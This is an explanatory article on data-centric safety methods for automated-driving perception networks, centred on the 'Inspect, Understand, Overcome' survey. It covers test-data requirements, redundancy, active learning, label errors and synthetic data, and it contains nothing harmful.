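# Data-centric safety methods in Sebastian Houben's survey: dataset optimization, synthetic data and corner cases

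## What does the survey say about data, and why is collecting more not enough?

Automated cars depend on perception networks, which are neural networks that turn camera or other sensor data into a description of the scene, such as where the pedestrians are. Engineers train the network on example images, each with a label (the correct answer, usually from a human annotator), instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They then test it on other labelled images. Data-centric safety methods try to make the network safer by choosing which images to record and which to label, producing more of them, and finding out what they leave out.

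Most of these methods serve one of two tasks. In object detection, the network draws a box around each object and classifies it. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection-over-union, or mIoU. For each class, one divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that either the network or the annotators assigned to that class, then averages the results over all classes. If annotators marked 100 pixels as person, the network marked 80, and 60 of these overlap, the score for that class is 60/120, or 50%. Because the person class is only one of the classes averaged, a network can miss many pedestrians and still have a fairly high mIoU.

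*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) surveys practical safety methods for neural networks, focusing mostly on automated driving. Its first technical section, "Dataset Optimization", covers training and test data.

### Where the survey came from, and whose views it holds

The survey came from KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), a German research project on AI perception in automated vehicles. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), 24 partners from industry and research worked on it from July 2019 to June 2022. The budget was 41 million euros, of which the federal economics ministry paid 19.2 million. Volkswagen led the consortium. Fraunhofer IAIS, a public research institute near Bonn, was deputy leader and coordinated the scientific work.

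Sebastian Houben took over the project lead at Fraunhofer IAIS in early 2020. He had previously worked on machine vision for cars and flying robots, and in October 2021 he became a professor at the Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences (Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems, *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Houben joins Autonomous Systems Group*, 2021). The survey appeared as a preprint in April 2021. Tim Fingscheidt, a professor in Braunschweig and one of its 41 authors, saw an early draft and thought it too good to remain a project deliverable. So it became the first part of an open-access book, *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022), whose second part contains 14 research chapters.

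Houben's coauthors wrote the survey's data section, so it should not be read as his opinion. The preprint names the writers of each part, but the book version does not. Matthias Rottmann, a mathematician at Wuppertal, wrote the opening and the part on active learning, and he wrote the part on outliers with Sujan Sai Gannamaneni. Julia Rosenzweig wrote the part on domains, and Falk Kappel wrote the part on augmentation. Alexander Pohl, Marco Hoffmann, Michael Mlynarski and Timo Sämann wrote the part on corner cases.

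Houben co-wrote the introduction, which states in two sentences that networks do worse than humans on data that differs in structure from their training data, and that how people collect data and how it drifts over time play a large part in this. *The path to secure AI*, a Lamarr Institute article for general readers that he wrote with Michael Mock, the project's scientific coordinator, goes slightly further. It attributes the problem to datasets that do not represent the real world and to change, such as differences in how pedestrians and streets look between countries and decades. It also describes verifying AI models as largely a matter of defining, selecting, compiling and maintaining a test dataset, which gives test data more weight than the survey's own data section does. Houben's later work is on other subjects. The projects he manages, according to H-BRS's *Prof. Dr Sebastian Houben*,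 concern drone seeding of damaged forests, digital twins of cities and factories, and data literacy for researchers.

The project has a successor, which suggests that the partners did not think the first one had settled the matter. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a 34.5-million-euro programme, again with 24 partners, that runs until February 2028 and builds its methods around one pedestrian detector and a mix of real and synthetic data. DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* describes standardising training and validation data as a key part of the programme.

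### The scheme, and the five parts on data

The survey relies on three terms. In the version that Fingscheidt and colleagues printed, a *safety concern* is a property of a network that rules out its use because no argument or experiment can establish how much risk remains. A *safety mechanism* is any feasible method that addresses one or more such concerns, and a *safety metric* measures how well a mechanism works. For example, if a segmentation network fails in fog, the failure is the concern, training on artificially fogged images is a mechanism, and the change in mIoU on real foggy images could be the metric. Most mechanisms address a single weakness, so Houben and colleagues expect that a safety argument (the structured reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptably safe) will have to combine many mechanisms.

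The data section does not carry this scheme through. It describes mechanisms, with pointers to the literature, but it does not pair each with a metric and reports no measured gains. It is best read as a map of the field around 2020, in five parts:

- Outlier detection: recognising inputs that are not representative of the training data, also called out-of-distribution inputs. Networks often give wrong answers on them with high confidence.
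- Active learning: letting the current network help choose which unlabelled images are worth labelling next.
- Domains: what happens when the data in use differs from the data in training.
- Augmentation: making extra training images by altering existing ones or generating new ones.
- Corner case detection: searching for inputs on which the AI function behaves unexpectedly or incorrectly. Other authors keep the term for rare combinations of conditions.

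The rest of the survey's discussion of data depends on the concept of domain shift, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in testing or use. Rosenzweig gives three definitions of a domain from the literature, and the choice among them affects what counts as a shift. In the first, a domain is a space of inputs with a probability distribution $P(x)$ over it. In the second, it is a distribution over inputs together with a function that assigns the labels. In the third, it is a set of labelled samples from a joint distribution $P(x, y)$ of inputs and labels. New weather or a new camera changes $P(x)$, so it counts as a shift under all three. If one annotation team marks a cyclist as a person and another does not, the difference counts as a shift only under the second and third.

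That second kind of shift reveals the section's largest gap, the lack of a part on label quality. The closest it comes is Rottmann's doubt about whether human annotators could work comfortably with the queries active learning would send them. Class balance, meaning whether the examples include enough pedestrians or cyclists, gets one sentence, in the part on augmentation. Coverage, or how much of a defined space of situations, features or network activations a dataset contains, does not come up until six sections later, under verification.

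The section does argue against simply collecting more data. Rottmann opens by warning that a dataset with little variety will hardly produce a network fit for the real world, and that the informative images can get lost in an "ocean of data". Gannamaneni and Rottmann add that no realistic training set can capture every situation. The world also keeps changing after the recording stops. These points are sensible but qualitative, so a determined manufacturer could still reply that it will drive further and label more until it has the numbers to prove the car safe.

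### How much test data would be enough?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, calculated what that reply would require. They measured harm in deaths and took their standard from the German transport ministry's ethics committee, which held that approval of automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving.

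Let $p$ be the probability of a fatal accident on any one kilometre, and treat kilometres as independent. A car then completes $N$ kilometres without a fatal accident with probability $(1-p)^N$. Testers want to rule out that the true rate is as high as $p$. They can do so if a clean record would be very unlikely at that rate, that is, if its probability is no more than some small $\alpha$, the risk they accept of passing a car that is not safe enough:

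$$(1-p)^N \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{-\ln \alpha}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{p}$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which is very accurate when $p$ is tiny. The numerator is about 3.0 for $\alpha = 5\%$ and 9.21 for $\alpha = 0.01\%$. So even a test with no accidents has to cover roughly three to nine times the average distance between accidents at the rate in question. A single death during the test raises the 3.0 to about 4.7.

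German roads saw 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues use this rate to calculate a number of camera frames. Because consecutive frames are nearly identical, they keep one frame for every 10 metres in the best case. They multiply by a statistical factor of 2.99, then by 10 because they assume people will expect a machine to be at least ten times safer than they are. Finally, they divide by one half because perception failure is only one possible cause of death in an automated car and may account for only part of the acceptable risk.

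| Step | Best case | Worst case | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | 2019 statistics; worst case adds an ad hoc factor of 10 |
| One frame per | 10 m: 2.5 × 10¹⁰ frames | 1 m: 2.5 × 10¹² frames | assumption |
| Statistical factor | × 2.99: 7.49 × 10¹⁰ | × 9.21: 2.30 × 10¹³ | the formula, with α = 5% or 0.01% |
| Extra safety expected of machines | × 10: 7.49 × 10¹¹ | × 100: 2.30 × 10¹⁵ | assumption |
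| Perception's share of the risk | ÷ 1/2: 1.50 × 10¹² | ÷ 1/10: 2.30 × 10¹⁶ | assumption |
| Labelling one frame | 0.775 euros | 22.50 euros | 5 min at the 2019 minimum wage; 90 min at an assumed 15 euros an hour |
| Total cost | 1.16 × 10¹² euros | 5.18 × 10¹⁷ euros | frames times cost |

In the best case, labelling 1.5 trillion frames therefore costs about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. In the worst case, 2.30 × 10¹⁶ frames at 22.50 euros each cost 5.18 × 10¹⁷ euros, or 518,000 trillion, as the table shows. The preprint's running text gives 51,800 trillion, which is ten times too low, and Fingscheidt and colleagues printed the same error in the book. The best case contains a smaller error, since five minutes at 9.19 euros an hour cost 0.766 euros, not 0.775. Correcting it lowers the total to 1.15 trillion euros. Neither error affects the argument.

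The two cases differ by a factor of about 15,000, and the whole difference comes from choices rather than measurements. The survey describes most of these choices as ad hoc and calls for public debate on several. It rejects discarding frames with no other road user in them, though this would save a lot of data, because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in scenes that a human would have called harmless. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the data by a factor of roughly 100, but even the best case would still require some 15 billion frames and cost about 12 billion euros.

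The weakest step in the calculation is the conversion from kilometres to labels. A fleet that drives billions of kilometres without a death needs no labels, only someone to count the deaths. Engineers need labels when they test the perception network on recordings before release, but then they count wrong outputs, which are far more common than deaths and mostly harmless. The calculation doesn't account for how often a wrong output leads to a death. The result is safest to read as an order-of-magnitude estimate of what proof without assumptions would require. At that level it holds up, because the best case would have to shrink more than a thousandfold before a carmaker could pay for it. Counting deaths on the road avoids the cost of labelling, but as Gottschalk and colleagues point out, the public then learns the risk only after the cars are in traffic.

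### Two networks in place of one

Safety engineers typically use redundancy to deal with rare failures. If two networks monitor the road and one correct answer is enough, the system fails only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the system's failure probability is the square of each network's, $p_{\text{system}} = p_{\text{sub}}^2$, so testers need only show that each network stays below the square root of the target. In the best case above, the target is one failure in 5 billion kilometres, and its square root is one in about 70,000. Testing both networks to that level takes 52.2 million frames, which cost about 40 million euros to label at the lower price. With three independent networks, testing takes 1.54 million frames.

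Correlation spoils this quickly. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two networks' errors, then for small probabilities

$$p_{\text{system}} \approx \rho\, p_{\text{sub}} + p_{\text{sub}}^2$$

and the first term dominates unless $\rho$ is about as small as $p_{\text{sub}}$ itself. A correlation of only 0.01 limits the saving to a factor of about 100. Nor can engineers just assert that the correlation is low enough. To demonstrate it they need a number of samples that again grows as one over the target probability, so the proof of independence takes about as much data as the test it was meant to replace.

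Gottschalk and colleagues then measured how strongly two networks' errors correlate on small image datasets. They trained pairs of simple classifiers on EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes), and varied whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and the method of setting initial weights. The errors correlated at 0.71 to 0.74 when the networks shared training data, but at only about 0.58 on letters and 0.65 on photographs when they didn't. Using a different architecture or initialisation made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, adding the second network removes only about 40% of the first one's rare failures.

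They also tried to make the errors less correlated by adding a training penalty for cases where one network gives weight to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. A very strong one lowered the correlation below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy from 91% to 72%. Using different views of the same object worked better. When five networks each received a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for different sensors, their errors correlated at about 0.24 without any penalty. The strongest penalty lowered this to 0.15, but four of the five networks then had accuracies between 17% and 38%.

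From the lowest correlations they found, the authors conclude that redundancy could cut the data requirement by at most a factor of ten, which would leave at least 150 billion frames. They acknowledge that these are toy problems, and a classifier that gets one letter in eleven wrong is poor evidence about failures that occur once in 70,000 kilometres. A camera and a radar may also fail more independently than two views of a digit. But anyone who claims independence has to show it, and the experiments give no reason to assume it. The authors name two other routes, computer-generated test images and better selection of the recorded frames that people label, and leave both to further research.

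## Which images should be labelled, and how good must the labels be?

Gottschalk and colleagues left open how much carmakers could save by choosing more carefully which frames people label. For training data, the usual way to choose is active learning. A fleet records far more images than anyone can afford to label, and many of them resemble images the network already handles well. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, describe the procedure as a loop:

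1. Engineers train a network on a small set of labelled images.
2. They run it on the unlabelled images and give each one a score that estimates how much its label would help.
3. Annotators label the images with the highest scores.
4. Engineers add these to the training set, retrain the network, and return to step 2 until the network is good enough or the budget is gone.

Researchers have proposed many scores for choosing which images to label, but Houben and colleagues thought only two strategies were feasible for deep networks. Uncertainty sampling picks images for which the network spreads its probability over several classes. Query by committee picks images on which several networks disagree.

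### Two scores and one example

Training a whole committee is expensive, and a single pass through one network is a poor guide to its uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout is a cheap way around both problems. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step. Gal and colleagues leave it on after training and pass the same image through the network $T$ times, so each pass uses a slightly different network. Let $p_c^t$ be the probability of class $c$ in pass $t$, and $\bar p_c$ its average over all passes. The first score, predictive entropy, measures how evenly the average spreads over the classes:

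$$H = -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

The second, mutual information (also called BALD), subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

$$I = H - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big(-\sum_c p_c^t \ln p_c^t\Big)$$

Suppose there are two classes, pedestrian and background. The network gives image A 0.5/0.5 on every pass. It gives image B 0.99/0.01 on half the passes and 0.01/0.99 on the other half. Both average 0.5/0.5, so both averages have an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Each pass on A also has an entropy of 0.693, which leaves a mutual information of 0. Each pass on B has an entropy of only 0.056, which leaves 0.637. The versions of the network give conflicting predictions for B, so a label would show some of them to be wrong. They all give even odds for A, perhaps because a grey smudge at that distance could be either class, so a label should improve the network much less.

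The difference mattered little in Gal and colleagues' test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network reached 5% error with 335 labels chosen by mutual information, 355 chosen by entropy and 835 chosen at random. It needed only 295 when the labels were chosen by a cruder score, one minus the highest average probability. Most handwritten digits are legible, so the pool probably held few images like A.

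Annotators work in batches, which creates a different problem for driving data. If one frame scores highly, so do its near-identical neighbours. *BatchBALD* (2019) shows that selecting images by mutual information can do worse than random selection, because it picks every copy of one informative image. Scoring the batch as a whole avoids this repetition.

### Boxes and pixels

A detector can classify a car with high confidence and still place its bounding box badly. In *Localization-Aware Active Learning for Object Detection*, Kao, Lee and colleagues (2018) therefore scored position and class separately. The survey describes this as treating the two losses separately, but computing a loss requires a label, and the images being scored have none.

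Their first score is for detectors that propose a rough region and then refine it into a final box. The tightness $T$ is the intersection-over-union of the proposed region and the final box, since a proposal that needs little refinement was probably well placed. If $P$ is the highest class probability, the box scores $|T + P - 1|$, and images with low scores go to the annotators. This favours boxes that are confident but loose, or tight but doubtful. Oddly, a box that is both very loose and very doubtful scores close to 1, so it is treated as uninteresting.

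The second score adds random noise to the image at six strengths and measures how far the boxes move. Adding such scores to ordinary class uncertainty cut the number of labelled images needed by up to 25%. The experiments used everyday photographs, with existing labels in place of human annotators.

For segmentation, the survey cites *CEREALS* (Mackowiak, Lenz and colleagues, 2018), which used Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. It divided each image into 128 sections of 128 × 128 pixels and requested labels for individual sections rather than whole images. It added up the entropy of the pixels in each section to get the section's information $I$. A second network, trained on records of where annotators had clicked, estimated the effort $C$ needed to label the section. With both scaled between 0 and 1, the best rule was to pick the sections with the highest $I(1-C)$.

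The loop started with 50 fully labelled images. The table gives the labelling effort needed to reach 95% of the mIoU that the same network achieves with the full training set, as a share of the effort needed to label the full set.

| Selection rule for sections | Pixels | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.57% | 29.86% |
| Highest entropy | 10.01% | 33.76% |
| Most disagreement among dropout passes | 11.59% | 24.81% |
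| High entropy and low estimated cost | not reported | 17.07% |

Selecting sections by entropy requires labelling only about a third as many pixels as random selection, but it takes slightly more clicks, presumably because uncertain sections contain many object boundaries. Any study that counts only images or pixels could therefore report a large reduction in work even if annotators do just as much. The click counts were themselves reconstructed, since a "robot user" supplied the existing Cityscapes labels.

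### The survey's two doubts

Rottmann ended his part of the survey by noting that most studies of active learning were academic, so they had not shown that it helps in real data collection. He was also unsure whether human annotators could handle the queries, particularly in segmentation.

Newer studies use more realistic driving tasks, but the first doubt remains. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) selects clips for training networks that plan the car's path directly from sensor data. It reports a clear advantage over older selection methods at budgets of 10%, 20% and 30% of the data. However, a method that improves the planned path often worsens the collision rate. When random selection went from 10% to 30% of the data, the average path error fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, while the collision figure fell from 0.67 to 0.37. Both measures come from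 recordings, and performance on recordings may not carry over to the road.

A gain of a few points over one random draw is weak evidence that a selection method beats random selection. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), written for ecologists, calls repeated random baselines the minimum standard, because reported results for random selection differ by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. It also cites work in which uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection over much of the learning curve. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), by contrast, takes its random selections from one shuffle of the pool.

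Rottmann's own group has found random selection hard to beat on driving data. In *Deep Active Learning with Noisy Oracle in Object Detection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2023) compared it with entropy-based selection on the driving dataset BDD100k. When a reviewer corrected some of the labels in both cases, entropy-based selection stayed ahead throughout, but only slightly.

*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second doubt with a trial in which 120 participants corrected boxes that a detector had drawn on images from KITTI, another driving dataset. For one group, the colour of each box showed how uncertain the detector was about its edges. That group's boxes overlapped the true ones by 88.98% on average, compared with 88.28% for the other participants, and the group took 24.76 seconds per image instead of 26.69.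 The gain in quality is small. When the analysis accounts for the quality of the detector's original boxes, the gain is statistically significant on the harder images but not across all images. The clearest effect was on which boxes people adjusted. Without the colours, they tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the bad ones alone.

So annotators can use a network's uncertainty when they see a whole image with boxes already on it. The trial did not test the kind of query Rottmann intended, in which annotators label an isolated patch of 128 × 128 pixels.

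### What wrong labels do

With no section on label quality, the survey simply has a "teacher" or "oracle" supply the labels in active learning, and leaves out what happens when the teacher is wrong. The main kinds of error do different damage:

| Label error | Effect on training | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: nobody marked a pedestrian | The network learns to treat similar people as background | Finding the pedestrian counts as a false alarm, and overlooking them costs nothing |
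| Misplaced: the box is too big or off to one side | The network learns imprecise edges | A well-placed box can count as a false alarm and a miss at once |
| Misclassified: a van carries the label "car" | The network learns the wrong class | The right answer counts as an error |
| Ambiguous: the image doesn't settle the matter | One annotator's guess becomes a fact | A reasonable answer can count as an error |

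Training can tolerate a fair amount of label error. In their active learning study, Schubert and colleagues made a fifth of the BDD100k training labels wrong, half by deleting boxes and half by changing their class. Mean average precision, the standard detection score, fell only from 50.0% to 48.9% on clean test images. On a simpler dataset of letters pasted into photographs, deleted boxes lowered it from 91.2% to 90.2%, and wrong classes lowered it to 89.2%. They suggest that deletions do less harm because training samples only some of the background, so an unmarked object is often never sampled, while a wrong class contributes an error at every training step.

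These errors were random, but human errors follow patterns. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) finds that most label errors in KITTI involve small objects. If annotators regularly skip distant pedestrians, the network is consistently trained to treat them as background, which should do more harm than the same number of random mistakes.

Test scores are less protected from label errors, since nothing averages the errors away. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, including Rottmann, 2025) measures how many of KITTI's pedestrian labels are wrong. Annotators first searched 1,497 images for every visible human. For each box, at least eleven people judged whether it held a real human, and at least eleven judged what that human was doing. Multiplying the share who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing or walking gives a soft label,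 which is a probability instead of a yes or no. If those shares are 10 of 11 and 9 of 11, the soft label is 0.74.

KITTI had 896 pedestrian labels in these images. Penquitt and colleagues found 384 errors: 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 whose box overlapped the correct one by less than half. Their headline figure, that at least 18% of labels are missing or inaccurate, counts only pedestrians who are at least 25 pixels tall, have a soft label of at least 0.8 and stand outside the regions that KITTI marks as incompletely labelled. Without these conditions the share is 49%. Raising the minimum height to 40 pixels, which leaves mostly people closer to the car, still gives 129 clear errors. Testing on such labels could not show that a network overlooks only one pedestrian in a thousand, because the labels contain far more errors than the network would make.

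Misplaced boxes also distort scores. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues relabelled KITTI images for their trial, the original labels overlapped the new labels by 84.7% on average, while the detector's boxes overlapped the new labels by 86.9%. Testing against the original labels would therefore penalise the detector in places where its boxes were more accurate. The errors can be much larger in three dimensions. Laser scanners record different objects at slightly different moments, so the box around a fast vehicle can end up where the vehicle no longer is. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in three datasets. The effect on benchmark scores is larger than the usual gap between leading methods, so some published rankings may reflect little more than label errors.

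### Finding and correcting the errors

Since the survey, Rottmann has worked on finding such errors automatically. Rottmann and Reese's *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (2022) presented the first method for segmentation. It looks for connected areas that the network assigns to a class but the labels do not, and uses the network's uncertainty to estimate whether the network or the label is wrong. When Rottmann and Reese removed labels from Cityscapes and from simulated scenes, the method found the vast majority of the missing labels.

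Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2023) do something similar for boxes in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*. They train a two-stage detector on the dataset, including its label errors. The first stage proposes regions that may hold an object, and the second refines the boxes and assigns classes. They then use the loss function from training to measure how much each box disagrees with the labels. For a class label, this loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. If the label is "car", the loss is 0.05 when the network gives that class a probability of 0.95, and 3.9 when it gives 0.02.

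Each kind of error raises a different part of the total:

- A missing label raises the first-stage class loss, because the detector finds an object where the labels have only background.
- A wrong class raises the second-stage class loss.
- A misplaced box raises the position losses of both stages.
- A label on empty background raises both class losses. To catch these, the method adds the labels themselves to the detector's proposals, since the detector would not have proposed a box there.

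People then review the boxes with the highest total loss. In samples of 200 flagged boxes per dataset, up to 71.5% were real errors in public driving and photo datasets, and 97% were in a company's images of car parts. The method relies on errors being rare and irregular, so that the network learns the correct pattern and the errors produce a high loss. When annotators consistently make the same mistake, the network learns it too, and the loss stays low.

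Those percentages measure how many alarms were justified, not how many errors were missed. Penquitt and colleagues could measure the misses because they had a nearly complete list of the errors. In one setting with 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian labels, one detector proposed boxes for 260 of them and another for only 186. With no minimum size, up to 66% of the errors were missed. Ranking by loss cannot recover a pedestrian for whom the detector never proposes a box, and safety engineers most need to know about the pedestrians that both the annotator and the detector overlook. *AutoVDC* (2025) instead checks labels with a model trained on both images and text. It found 39 wrong labels in a KITTI test set, including boxes around completely hidden objects.

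Correcting labels also takes time. Annotators took 44 seconds on average to draw a box. Asking eleven people "Is it a pedestrian?" took 38 seconds of combined work per box and introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-effort corrections can add more mistakes than they remove. Their full checking procedure required about 125 seconds and 48 answers per box.

An active learning budget therefore has to cover both new labels and repairs. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues with imperfect annotators, spending about a fifth of the budget on reviewing the labels with the highest loss gave the best results. At 2,000 actions on the dataset of pasted letters, random selection without review reached 69.0% mean average precision. Adding review raised this to 72.1%, and selecting images by entropy as well raised it to 75.1%. Reviewing labels at random was worse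 than not reviewing them. On BDD100k, review made a much bigger difference than the choice between entropy and random selection.

### When the informative images are the hard ones

Those simulations spread the errors evenly over all objects, but in practice distance, blur and occlusion make some objects hard for both the network and the annotator. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) identifies this as a basic problem of uncertainty sampling, because the more uncertain an example is, the more likely its label is wrong. In the earlier example, selecting by entropy is as likely to send image A to the annotators as image B, even though they will have to guess A's label. Selecting by mutual information should avoid A if the dropout passes represent the network's epistemic uncertainty well.

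Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection*, found this problem in images from roadside cameras. Even experts struggled to locate distant or half-hidden objects from the roadside view alone and needed a second view from a vehicle. The researchers divided images into those that people could interpret from the roadside view alone and those they could not, then trained a detector on each group, using equal amounts of data. The detector trained on the ambiguous images did worse on cars and pedestrians and about the same on cyclists. Both detectors used the dataset's original labels, so the ambiguous images themselves probably contained too little to learn from. Their selection method starts by favouring images for which the network's depth estimates have low uncertainty, which is nearly the opposite of uncertainty sampling,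 and it outperformed the uncertainty-based methods they tried.

How much wrong labels add to this is less clear. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested their effect with simple classifiers on three tables of measurements, from tumours, banknotes and a telescope. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on all three by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the learning curve. Errors concentrated on difficult cases reduced that lead more than random errors did on the tumour data, but not on the other two. On average, uncertainty sampling still beat random selection even with 30% of labels wrong. On the telescope data with correct labels, it raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, by 1.1 points, but lowered the share of real signals found at a 10% false-alarm rate by 9.2 points. A pedestrian detector could likewise improve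 its overall score while missing more people at the setting the car uses.

Networks and people don't always find the same images hard. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight networks with groups of annotators on small photographs and on faces. The rank correlation between a network's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.55, where 1 would mean the same order. On half the photographs, all eight networks agreed while the annotators did not, but this figure is less reliable than the correlation because each image had about 51 annotators and a single mistake counted as disagreement. If a carmaker pays for extra annotators only where its network is uncertain, many doubtful labels will go into the dataset unchecked.

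## Can altered and computer-generated images replace recorded ones?

Labelling images by hand takes time and leads to mistakes. Rendered images avoid both problems, because the program that draws a pedestrian can also record which pixels belong to it. Nikolenko notes in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019) that building the 3D models is still mostly manual work, but once built, they can produce an almost unlimited number of labelled images. Houben and colleagues treat synthetic images as one of two kinds of augmentation. The other kind, altering images already in the dataset, takes much less work.

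### Altering images and making new ones

Simple alterations change an image but should leave its label correct. Houben and colleagues list flipping, cropping, rotating, zooming, blurring, and changing colour and contrast. Random erasing blanks out part of an image so that the network learns to recognise half-hidden objects. Another technique mixes two images. Engineers still have to check that the label is correct after the change. Mirroring turns a "keep right" sign into a "keep left" sign, and an erased rectangle can completely cover a distant pedestrian, which leaves the label "person" on a blank patch.

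Other methods create new samples. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its features, and rebuilds the image from them. If images of two cyclists have features $a$ and $b$, then $a + \lambda(b-a)$ gives the features of a new one, which lie halfway between them for $\lambda = 0.5$ and beyond the second for $\lambda = 1.5$. Falk Kappel, who wrote this part of the survey, notes that such samples are hard to interpret and tend to help less than changes to the image itself. Generative models produce whole images. The best known in 2021 was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Style transfer keeps the content of an image but gives it the look of another, for example turning day into night.

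To make an adversarial example, a program searches for a small change to an image that makes the network give a wrong answer, such as a faint pattern that changes its output from "pedestrian" to "background". Engineers add the altered image to the training set with its correct label. Even if no camera ever records that pattern, the error shows that the network's boundary between the two classes is too close to the original image. Training on the altered image pushes the boundary away.

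Engineers can also automate the choice of alterations, as in AutoAugment and population-based augmentation, the two methods the survey cites. They specify which alterations are allowed, and a program searches for the selection that gives the best score on held-out images. If none of those images shows fog, the score won't reflect any benefit artificial fog has in real fog, and the program may leave it out.

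### More examples of rare classes

Augmentation can also produce extra examples of rare classes. Suppose a dataset shows 10,000 pedestrians, of whom ten use wheelchairs. Flipping and recolouring can turn those ten images into a hundred, so the network sees wheelchair users ten times as often during training. But the images still show the same ten people, and the network may memorise them and fail to detect other wheelchair users. The extra copies also make the class more common in training than on the road. The survey's section on domains lists such differences in class frequency as one cause of domain shift.

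Altered copies are more useful when they add something the dataset lacks. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) took about 600 real clips of vulnerable road users and sharp left turns and generated 3,000 versions with different weather and lighting. When they added these to the training data of a network that predicts the car's path, the network's average error in scenes with vulnerable road users fell from 0.774 to 0.692. The training set already contained the originals, so the gain must come from the new weather and lighting.

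Rendering can also add new objects. *SynthDrive* (2025) mixed synthetic images of rare objects into nuScenes, a real driving dataset. Adding 20% more data raised mean average precision by 2.1% overall and by 4.0% for motorcycles, which are rare in the real data.

### Imitating the camera

Rendered images look different from recorded ones, partly because most renderers assume a perfect camera. Korbinian Hagn and Oliver Grau, researchers at Intel, tried to reduce this difference in a chapter of the book built around the survey. The idea had some support from earlier experiments, described by Nikolenko, on estimating motion between frames. In those experiments, realistic scenes were unnecessary, but imitating the flaws of a specific camera improved results on real images.

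Hagn and Grau process each rendered image in five steps:

1. Blur it by averaging over small squares of pixels.
2. Distort the red and blue channels in opposite directions, which produces coloured fringes towards the edges of the image.
3. Add random noise.
4. Set the exposure so that a fixed share of the brightest pixels, initially 2%, becomes pure white.
5. Apply a gamma curve, which changes how brightness in the scene maps to pixel values.

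They took the initial settings from Cityscapes, the dataset of real street scenes. They measured noise on evenly coloured areas in about ten images, and fringing on traffic signs near the edges of ten images.

To find out how well the result could stand in for real data, they compared two segmentation networks on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. One had trained on rendered images and the other on Cityscapes. For each network they calculated a separate score per image, the intersection-over-union averaged over 11 classes, and sorted the scores from lowest to highest. The earth mover's distance between the two lists is the average gap between scores of the same rank:

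$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|p_{(i)} - q_{(i)}\right|$$

If one network scores 40 and 40 on two images and the other scores 20 and 60, both average 40, but the distance between them is 20. Because the distance compares sorted scores, two networks that fail on different images can have a distance of zero.

Like usefulness for training, this distance depends on direction. On BDD100k, a network trained on Mapillary Vistas, a very varied street dataset, comes within 1.42 of one trained on BDD100k itself. In the other direction the distance is 10.36. The Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how similar two sets of images are, is 29.66 both ways.

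Hagn and Grau used the distance to tune the camera settings. They first trained a network for 15 passes through the unaltered rendered images. In each round of tuning, they then applied the current settings, trained for one more pass, measured the distance on Cityscapes, and used an optimizer to adjust the settings. They stopped when further changes made almost no difference.

The rendered set had 21,802 training images, compared with 2,975 in Cityscapes. All scores in the table are for real Cityscapes images.

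| Training images | mIoU | People | Cars | Trucks | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, no camera effects | 40.37% | 51.27% | 34.46% | 1.74% | 32.67 |
| Rendered, measured camera effects | 44.71% | 59.22% | 70.06% | 7.39% | 29.84 |
| Rendered, tuned camera effects | 47.63% | 59.74% | 64.06% | 6.42% | 26.48 |
| Real Cityscapes images | 81.56% | 82.55% | 93.67% | 81.62% | – |

The best rendered set closed only about 18% of the gap to real data, even with seven times as many images. The network still failed almost completely on trucks. Nearly all of the improvement for people came from the measured settings, and tuning worsened the results for cars and trucks.

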